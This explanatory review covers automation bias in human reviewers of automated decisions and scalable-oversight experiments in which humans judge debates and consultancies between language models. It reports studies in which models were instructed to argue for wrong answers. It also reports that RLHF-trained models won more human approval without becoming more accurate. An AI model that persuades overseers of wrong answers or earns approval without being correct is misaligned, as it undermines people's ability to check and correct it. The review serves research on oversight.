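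The reply is persuasive as long as developers keep building more capable models, which they are doing, but it doesn't remove the circularity. A chain of judges needs a first judge that people can check by themselves. Kenton and colleagues could use their judge in an experiment because they had the answers to the problems.

### Use at frontier laboratories

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that "there is no documented case" of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. They cited no source for this claim, and whether it is true depends on what counts as such a protocol.

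Neither of two Google DeepMind publications on debate describes Google using the method to train a model it has released. Kenton and colleagues present their training runs as a research result on competition mathematics, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton leave less clear-cut tasks to future work. But laboratories publish only part of how they train their models, so a lack of documents is weak evidence that no laboratory uses debate to train released models.

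The statement looks wrong if the term covers the wider family of methods. Overman and Bayati's survey of scalable oversight includes Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Anthropic has said publicly since 2023 that it uses this method to train Claude. Critique has also come close to production. In 2024, OpenAI said it was beginning to bring models like CriticGPT, which points out errors in ChatGPT's code, into the process its human trainers use to rate answers.

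## Automation bias among people who review automated decisions

Green's case against relying on human oversight depends on the claim that reviewers cannot reliably tell good recommendations from bad ones. Psychologists began testing this in the 1990s with people who monitored simulated aircraft, and found that many followed a computer's advice even when the other instruments contradicted it. Researchers have since run similar experiments with radiologists, pathologists, army cadets, police officers, civil servants and paid online workers. The results vary widely, partly because people behave differently in different jobs and researchers measure different things.

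### Bias, reliance and aversion

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave automation bias its name, which Article 14 of the AI Act also uses for over-reliance on automated systems. They described it as a mental shortcut in which people rely on the machine's cue instead of searching for information themselves. It can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error).

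The caseworker makes a commission error if she confirms the cleaner's £1,900 debt while the duplicate wages are in the file in front of her. She could make an omission error only if she were responsible for all 10,000 claims but opened just the 500 that the software flagged. She never sees the unflagged claims, so an overpayment among them is a failure of the office's process rather than an error by her.

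A reviewer can be justified in following advice that turns out to be wrong. Suppose that a caseworker gets 70% of claims right by herself, the software gets 90% right, and she can't tell from the file when the software is wrong. She does best by always following it, even though she will then be wrong 10% of the time. Her reliance becomes automation bias when she could have found evidence of the error and didn't look, or saw it and gave it too little weight. To test for automation bias, an experimenter therefore needs cases in which participants could have detected the error, and needs to know what they would have decided without the advice.

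Anchoring is a related effect. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, define it as giving disproportionate weight to the first piece of information one receives, which may be a machine's suggestion. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves someone:

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Here $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the software suggests 40%, and she settles on 30%, then $w = 0.5$. The value of $w$ would be 0 if she had ignored the software and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

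Moving halfway toward the advice can be sensible, because the average of two equally accurate estimates with independent errors is usually better than either. So a weight of 0.5 is a bias only if the advice deserves less, which depends on how good the software is.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes it as rejecting algorithmic recommendations in favour of one's own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the effect. In its experiments, people who had seen a forecasting model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account,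 the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The same person can follow the software when it is wrong about one file and overrule it when it is right about the next. A low rate of the first mistake, a commission error, is not enough to show good judgment, because a caseworker who ignored the software completely would never make one.

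### Counting abandoned judgments

To measure commission errors directly, a researcher asks people for a judgment, shows them the advice, and asks again. If someone was right at first and switches to a wrong answer after wrong advice, that is a negative consultation. If someone was wrong at first and the advice corrects them, that is a positive consultation. The most informative rate is

$$\frac{\text{correct first judgments abandoned after wrong advice}}{\text{correct first judgments that met wrong advice}}$$

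Many studies divide by all the judgments instead, which gives a much smaller number. Say a caseworker judges 100 claims alone and gets 80 right. The software is wrong about 20 claims, including 15 that she had judged correctly. After seeing its advice, she abandons 6 of those 15 correct judgments. Her rate is 40% by the formula (6 out of 15), but only 6% as a share of all 100 claims.

She may still do better with the software. If its advice also leads her to correct 10 of her 20 original mistakes, she gets 84 answers right instead of 80. Automation bias and an overall benefit can easily occur together, so a study that reports only one of them is hard to interpret.

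The method can't measure omission errors, because participants have to judge every case. It may also understate the problem in ordinary work, because people who have committed themselves to an answer may hold on to it more firmly than people who see the advice first, as most caseworkers do. Some participants would also have changed their minds without advice, so a study needs a comparison group that judges the same cases twice without it. Many studies don't have one.

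### From the cockpit to the clinic

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported one of the first controlled tests in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it missed, while students with only the gauges responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them that the gauges were completely reliable.

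The comparison with unaided students strengthens the first result because it shows that the events were easy to notice and that the aid made people stop looking. But students who have just learned a task might trust a computer more than professionals do. Mosier and colleagues had already run a similar test on experienced airline pilots in a simulator, published in 1998. Nearly all of the pilots who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many of them later remembered supporting signs of a fire that had never appeared. The shutdowns are easier to defend than the false memories, because ignoring a real fire is worse than losing a healthy engine.

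Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed the evidence, mainly in medicine, in *Automation bias* (2012). In studies that counted negative consultations, clinicians abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice from clinical software raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so clinicians who would be wrong in 20% of cases by themselves would be wrong in about 25% with misleading advice.

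*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), a study of breast-cancer screening, found a far larger effect. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one to a standard category of suspicion. The researchers showed them suggested categories, presented as coming from an AI system, but had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
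|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Experience helped almost entirely when the suggestion was wrong. Because the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, it doesn't show how many mammograms radiologists would have misread unaided. If the very experienced group would have got 60% right unaided, for instance, then wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points and right suggestions raised it by about 22.

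Rosbach and colleagues did collect unaided answers. Their 28 participants all worked in pathology, and most had more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's help. The study used a real system, which was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

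The AI reduced participants' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had a ten-second countdown. To count negative consultations, the researchers scored an estimate as right if it and the true figure were on the same side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common DNA test requires. Participants switched sides to agree with the AI in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times.

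So the AI's advice made estimates more accurate on average, but among these switches it did slightly more harm than good. Both can be true because a small change can move an estimate across the threshold. If the true figure is 23%, a pathologist who moves from 20% to 26% is as far from the truth as before, but a laboratory might now run a test on a sample that has too little tumour DNA.

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 changes by 560 cases and report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which they compare with Goddard's range. Those 560 include every case in which the AI was right, so participants must have abandoned a larger share of the correct answers that the AI contradicted. However, nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation between a person's two estimates of the same image.

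Participants gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier figure a weight of 0.55. The countdown raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. Negative consultations were no more frequent with the countdown (19 cases) than without it (19 cases), but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. That comparison rests on very few cases. More experienced participants relied on the AI somewhat less.

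### Annotators and cadets

Medical studies are usually small because specialists' time is expensive. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the figure above each table, supposedly from an AI, was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, and four of the seven that counted toward the score were wrong.

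Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, which made rejecting more work than accepting. As the researchers had predicted, they rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. This difference disappeared in a model that controlled for participants' characteristics. The caseworker who must justify only her rejections in writing is in a similar position. If the office dropped that rule, she would probably reject more false flags and more correct ones.

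Promising £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps because it was too little money or because people were already trying. It also made no difference whether the first three AI figures were all right or all wrong. Participants don't seem to have formed a lasting impression of the AI from those figures, although Dietvorst and colleagues' work suggests people would turn against an AI that began with three mistakes.

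People's attitudes mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Their advantage in accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong, so the result doesn't mean that an office should hire sceptics. For example, a sceptic might accept 20% of wrong figures and reject 20% of right ones, while an enthusiast accepts 40% of wrong figures and rejects 5% of right ones. With four wrong figures in seven, as in the experiment, the sceptic would be right 80% of the time and the enthusiast 75%. If only one figure in twenty were wrong, the sceptic would still be right 80% of the time, but the enthusiast would be right 93% of the time.

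Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so their experiment can't show how many errors the suggestions caused. Participants caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke one of the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Many people may not have understood the rule. In that case they would have made the same mistake without the suggestions, so it wouldn't be automation bias.

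Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could see every feature they needed, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

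These shares are also low partly because they include trials with correct advice. On trials where the AI was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, so the cadets' rate is still less than half the public's. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may be the reason, but they acknowledge that their design can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, they did the task in 2025 rather than 2022, and they got 77% correct in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. The model adjusts for practice scores, but it can't adjust for everything that leads someone to choose, and get into, a military academy.

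Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias. There is reason to doubt this, because these rates probably include many people who were right at first and had no reason to switch when the AI agreed with them. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked at trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people did five easier rounds each, which makes 3,510 trials, and about 45% of all trials came with AI advice. That would give roughly 1,580 easier trials with AI advice of any kind, which is close to the 1,592 they analysed.

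In the same study, cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst (6.1%) as after advice from an AI (6.5%), which complicates the idea that people defer to machines in particular. They responded much more to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of trials when told it had been through extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when told this was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a readiness to take advice from anyone who sounds competent.

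### Experts doing their own work

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate automation bias because participants don't care about the result. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) suggest this in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, after comparing studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. They list nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The latter four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Most of the other nine used either paid online workers, who judged things like whether a criminal would reoffend, or people with relevant training who did an unfamiliar task. A few studies did find automation bias among experts doing realistic work, but their evidence was much weaker. Ziadeh and Knoche think people who get nothing from a careful answer do the minimum, which is to accept the AI's recommendation.

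The comparison is informal, and its numbers are unreliable. It counts one study twice, and its groups for the nine studies add up to ten. The studies also differed in more than who took part. Many of those that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a present fact. A small study may also fail to detect automation bias that is present.

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias without removing it. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions badly misled radiologists, though the more experienced ones were misled less. More experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI. Neither experiment had consequences for a patient, so neither shows whether people are more careful when a mistake would hurt someone.

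The best evidence from real decisions comes from the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County whom Green cites as an exception. They answer a hotline and decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. When the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had sometimes wrongly returned zeros, so staff had been seeing miscalculated scores.

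In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff had changed their decisions after the software arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though no one had told them which scores were faulty, and even when overruling it required the supervisor's approval.

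"Wrong" here means different from the score that the software should have calculated. That recalculated score may itself have been wrong about the child, and most of the faulty scores were close to the recalculated ones. The errors also weren't assigned at random, so this was not an experiment. Still, it is a clear counterexample, from people doing their own jobs, to the claim that reviewers can't catch a system's errors.

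The hotline workers probably managed it because they had other information. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which could show if the software had wrongly counted someone's previous contacts with the agency as zero. A radiologist looks at the same image as the AI and can check its suggestion only against her own reading. The caseworker with the cleaner's file is in the hotline workers' position if she has time to open the payment history or ring the employer, but closer to the radiologist's if she sees only a score.

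Other features of the task also affect automation bias, but researchers disagree about the direction of some effects. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, and most evidence of algorithm aversion comes from forecasting. Yet Ziadeh and Knoche found automation bias mainly in studies of forecasting. Evidence on time pressure is also mixed. Researchers agree more that complex tasks and reliable systems increase reliance. Kahn and colleagues quote a review in which people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Reviewers have a reason to check a reliable system less, because errors take longer to find. If one flag in a hundred is false and each check takes ten minutes, a caseworker can expect to spend nearly 17 hours checking for each error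 she finds.

Together, these studies support a weaker claim than Green's premise. Wrong advice leads some people, experts as well as beginners, to give up right answers. This happens in anywhere from a few per cent of cases to a majority, depending on the task, the reviewer's experience and the other information available. There is little evidence that money or effort changes how often this happens. An agency therefore can't apply a detection rate from the literature to its own staff.

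### Following the advice that fits

Some reviewers defer selectively. *‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. This is partly reasonable, since advice that contradicts an experienced officer's judgment is more likely to be wrong than advice that agrees with it. But an officer who wrongly suspects someone will accept a recommendation that repeats the mistake and reject one that would correct it.

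Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for a more troubling version of this, in which people follow advice when it fits a stereotype about the person it concerns. They tested for it in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) with three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants making a staffing decision about teachers saw a prediction that one teacher would perform poorly, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some heard that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

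The first experiment, with 605 people, found no automation bias, defined as deferring more to the algorithm than to the expert. The second, with 904 people, found the same and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when it was about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

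The third experiment is the most relevant to oversight because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. It found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm that treated some nationalities as riskier. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't test it. Officials may also be less prone to selective adherence than the public, or the earlier result may have been a fluke. So their work doesn't establish that officials are more likely to follow an algorithm's advice when it matches stereotypes.

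Ben Green and Yiling Chen found a similar racial pattern in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They had 554 online workers read short profiles of criminal defendants and estimate the risk that each would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Some workers also saw an algorithm's estimates, but they were still less accurate than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't reliably tell how accurate they or the algorithm had been. Seeing the estimates also led them to predict higher risks for Black defendants and lower risks for white ones. The participants weren't judges, and they had nothing at stake beyond a small payment.

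Data from real courts are consistent with this. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study in which the gap between Black and white defendants' incarceration rates grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges overrode scores of low or moderate risk more often when the defendant was Black, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Selective deference can also favour defendants. In Maryland, where people had miscalculated some recommended sentences, judges tended to follow recommendations for violent offences that were mistakenly too lenient and to discount those that were too harsh. In Allegheny County, the software did not significantly change the racial and economic disparities that De-Arteaga and colleagues examined.

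Selective deference can be unfair even when it leaves average accuracy unchanged. Suppose the benefits software wrongly flags 500 people in each of two groups. One caseworker rejects 40% of the false flags in each group, sparing 200 people in each. Another finds it easier to believe that people in the second group have been overpaid. She rejects 60% of the false flags in the first group and 20% in the second, sparing 300 people in the first and 100 in the second. Both caseworkers reject 400 of the 1,000 false flags, but with the second caseworker, a wrongly flagged person's chance of ending up with a false debt is 40% in the first group and 80% in the second.

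An audit of the software would find nothing wrong, and neither would a test that measured only how many false flags caseworkers catch overall. The office has to measure detection separately for each group, which takes many more test cases. About 90 planted flags per group would reveal a gap as large as the one between 60% and 20%. The office would need roughly 375 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 45% and 35%. That is 750 in all, more than its software flags in a month.

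## Human judges of stronger models

People in the automation-bias experiments could often have caught the machine's mistake by checking more carefully. Scalable oversight researchers want to know what happens when careful checking isn't enough. This is hard to test because they still need ground truth to score the judge.

### Sandwiching

Researchers usually handicap the judge. They choose questions that experts can answer, then recruit judges who lack the experts' training or can't see a document the answer depends on. These judges stand in for humanity facing a more capable system, and the experts' answers serve as ground truth. Ajeya Cotra proposed this approach in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'.

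For example, a person who has never studied law might have to choose between two answers to a question about contracts. She can question a model, or read a debate between two copies of it, but she can't see which answer a lawyer has confirmed. If she chooses correctly more often after reading debates than by herself, the debates have helped her. Carro and colleagues add that she should also end up with justified confidence in the answer. Outside an experiment, nobody will tell her whether she was right, so her confidence has to guide what she does next.

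Judges who haven't seen a document are less handicapped than judges who lack expertise, because someone who hasn't read a short story could read and understand it in half an hour.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind. Participants answered exam questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, and questions about long passages that they had too little time to read. Their only help was an unreliable language model they could chat with. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did unaided. Bowman and colleagues called this chat a trivial baseline, and took the result as a sign that researchers could usefully study scalable oversight with the models then available.

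In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer questions about a passage they couldn't read in full. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates, mostly between people. The debaters had read a story that the judge had not, and could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) attributes many of the errors in consultancy to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote evidence that the other debater leaves out.

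In Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiments, where the debaters were language models, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor any arguments. Khan and colleagues also varied the strength of the consultant. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate, because each consultant had instructions to defend the wrong answer half the time and a judge who always agreed would be right only half the time.

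Those consultants misled people because researchers told them to. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that ordinary training on human approval can have a similar effect. They trained models with RLHF and gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. People approved more of the models' answers after training, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about passages and by 18 points on programming tasks.

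### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues' participants may have outperformed the model without overseeing it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and suggested that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of questions with four options each, and guesses the rest. She gets 55% right by herself. Suppose the model gets 65% right, both on the questions she knows and on the others. With the simple strategy of answering the questions she knows and accepting the model's answers to the rest, she gets 79% right. That is 14 points more than the model, and she hasn't evaluated any of its arguments. But if a better model correctly answers every question she knows, her knowledge adds nothing, and she repeats every mistake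 the model makes on the others.

The length of the conversations is the evidence for this. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, and those who answered incorrectly sent 5.6. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If participants had caught errors by cross-examining the model, one might expect longer conversations to go with better answers.

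But people also talk longer about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong even if talking helped. So the conversation lengths are consistent with the simple strategy but don't prove that people used it. On the questions about passages, length made no difference to accuracy, and Recchia and colleagues accept that the strategy doesn't explain why participants beat the model there.

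### Worse than the model alone

For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that participants would know little about. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. The model was a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 according to the paper's method section, although the introduction names GPT-4.

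Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They learned techniques for questioning it, such as clearing the conversation and asking again to see whether it contradicted itself. Half of them first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer.

Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone answered 75% correctly, so they would have done better to copy its answers, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.007$). They found the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, but their overall score implies that they ended up with the wrong answer to about 100 of the 576 that it got right.

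Some of the 72 successes were luck. In 20 of them, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 40, participants did what an overseer should do by drawing out contradictions, probing the model in different ways to work out the answer, or both. The remaining 12 had various causes, and four of those participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant.

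Participants who had read arguments for both sides scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that was not significant. But reading both arguments clearly improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it is consistent with the lack of a clear overall effect. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so even a 16-point gain on those would raise the overall score by only four points. The researchers found no matching loss on the questions the model got right.

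They doubt that catching contradictions will keep working, because a model that holds a false belief consistently, or that deceives people competently, won't contradict itself. They also tried to pass on the participants' skills by having GPT-3.5 imitate each person's questioning on 72 similar questions. The best imitation raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, but apparently only because that participant's long conversations gave the model more chances to revise its answers.

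### Checking the answer online

Seven minutes per question, with no outside sources, may have been too little. In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time and let them search the web. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and earned at least $17.50 per question. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and estimated again. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using any AI system, and gave a final estimate. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 used in the study was again right 75% of the time.

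Half of the participants also received suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer. One question was about the best Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 chose a sentence with the word *klaku* over one with *krixa*, which it translated as "scream". Its suggestions included looking up both words.

The suggestions didn't help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. One likely reason is that experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with suggestions did significantly worse. This difference disappeared among the other 39, who worked under revised instructions and earned a bonus of $15 for each correct answer.

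A separate group of ten people used the web without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answers lowered good researchers' scores, but a larger group could test this.

The more troubling result is that participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching the web, even when the answer was wrong and even when they could earn a bonus for being right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who finds that one of GPT-4's claims is true may take this as evidence that the whole answer is correct.

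An individual can reasonably become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose every answer makes five claims, and a wrong answer contains exactly one false claim. A participant who thinks the answer is 75% likely to be right checks three claims at random and finds that all three are true. A wrong answer would pass this test 40% of the time, so her new estimate should be

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.4} \approx 88\%$$

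But with the other 60% of wrong answers she would find the false claim, and her confidence would fall sharply. Sound research should therefore lower average confidence in wrong answers. In the study, average confidence rose, so something was misleading the participants.

Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the sources may also have been misleading. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, and it was trained on much the same web that the participants searched. If the easiest pages to find on those 12 questions point to the wrong answer, people who had never seen GPT-4's answer might have made the same mistakes. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a much larger group without AI answers, and would have to compare that group's confidence on those 12 questions with the confidence of participants who saw GPT-4's answers.

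If confirmation bias is the cause, it could also weaken methods such as debate, because a judge often knows or can guess the model's own answer before the debate begins. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who has to determine whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned. The evaluator knows what the model claims, has seen it be right about many other things, and may work for an organisation that hopes the claim is true.

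They also argue that researchers should compare oversight methods with what they call open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers. In 2025 they knew of no published test in which a method using human judges had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. It limits the negative results to the simple methods and settings tested, and accepts that they reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. Both studies used models from 2023. A current model would probably get more of these questions right, so it would be even harder for a non-expert to improve on its answers by overruling it.

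### Debates about supersonic aircraft

In an October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues tested both human and model judges, using the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned such flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research but then concluded that the technology wasn't viable.

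Each of the 507 participants chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Most then read three rounds of debate, with one copy of the model assigned to each statement. In the consultancy condition, participants questioned one copy that defended its assigned statement. Everybody then chose again, and some also discussed the question with other people or with two models.

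| Condition | People | Correct before | Correct at the end | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 56 → 71 |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 57.1% | 63 → 76 |

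After correction for the number of tests, the improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% was the only statistically significant change in accuracy in the table. Of the 92 people in that condition, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. In consultancy, 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose by 16 points. People who talked to one another after the debate also became more confident but no more accurate.

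The debate group started well below 50%, so random switching would also have raised its score. But if the 23 people who switched had done so at random, only 13 or 14 of them would have ended up with the right statement, so the debates probably did help. It is less certain that debate worked better than consultancy. The debate group finished with 53 correct out of 92 and the consultancy group with 39 out of 80, a difference that chance would produce about a quarter of the time. The difference in how much the groups improved is larger, but partly because the debate group started so low.

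Two other groups provide a better estimate of the size of the effect. The people who later joined a discussion had first read the same kind of debate and answered alone. Among all 324 people who did this, the share who were right rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This average gain of about ten points is smaller than the headline figure of 16, but it is based on more than three times as many people.

All these percentages depend on how Carro and colleagues chose their sample. Before answering the specific question, participants said which of two general claims they believed, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build reliable ones. The researchers wanted about half of each group to hold the false belief, so that they could observe debate both correcting and misleading people. Where the split was uneven, they removed some responses at random from the larger side.

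In the debate condition, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among the 45 people with a false general belief, so most of them still chose the wrong statement after the debate. Among the 47 with a true belief, it rose from 62% to 70%. If 80% of the public held the true belief, a representative sample would have gone from about 53% to 65%. Neither subgroup's improvement was significant by itself after correction, and some subgroups in the other conditions had as few as 32 people.

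The highest accuracy, 65.3%, came from weighted voting. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combined their answers, weighting each by the person's confidence. The group members never met or voted. A simple majority was right in 45 groups (62.5%), and the weighted vote was right in 47. Three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, so the simple majority did about as well as arithmetic predicts. Voting is an easy way to improve human judgment, but it works only when people are right more than half the time and don't all make the same mistakes.

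After a debate, judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. In a pool of judgments from the debate and discussion conditions, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those with a confidence of at least 85. Only about 28% of judgments were that confident, so a developer who relied on this threshold would need another way to handle the rest.

### A model that lies on instruction

The false side in these debates may have been unusually weak. Claude Opus 4.5 had to defend whichever statement it was given, even though its developer had trained it to be truthful. Its arguments also had to be consistent with the general false belief. In the supersonic example, the dishonest debater had to claim that nobody had built a reliable supersonic passenger aircraft, while its opponent could point to Concorde. In a separate 2025 study, Carro and others found that AI debaters are more persuasive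 when they argue for what they seem to believe. A model that chose its own falsehoods, or had learned from thousands of debates which falsehoods work, might be much harder to beat.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues pointed out that assigning sides also makes consultancy too easy to beat, because real models are usually right. Carro and colleagues used weaker commercial models as judges, and these chose the correct statement between 85% and 93% of the time before reading any debate. Participants who simply asked one of these models would have been right far more often than those who read a debate between two copies of a stronger model, of whom 58% were right.

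Debate still has a purpose, because it is meant for situations in which people have reason to distrust the model's answer and can't safely copy it. But the experiment doesn't show whether debate can beat deferring to the model when the model is usually right and occasionally wrong. Recchia and colleagues set that test, and their own simple methods failed it. A useful next experiment would let the model choose its side, debate only those choices, and count separately how often judges catch its genuine mistakes.

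### When no expert has the answer

All of these experiments can only use questions that someone can settle. The correct answer has to be short, agreed on and supported by existing evidence. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from sources such as NASA, though no specialist checked the final wording. An honest debater on such a topic can point to good evidence. On an open research problem, that evidence may not exist or may take years to gather, and the honest debater may only be able to say that the other side hasn't proved its case.

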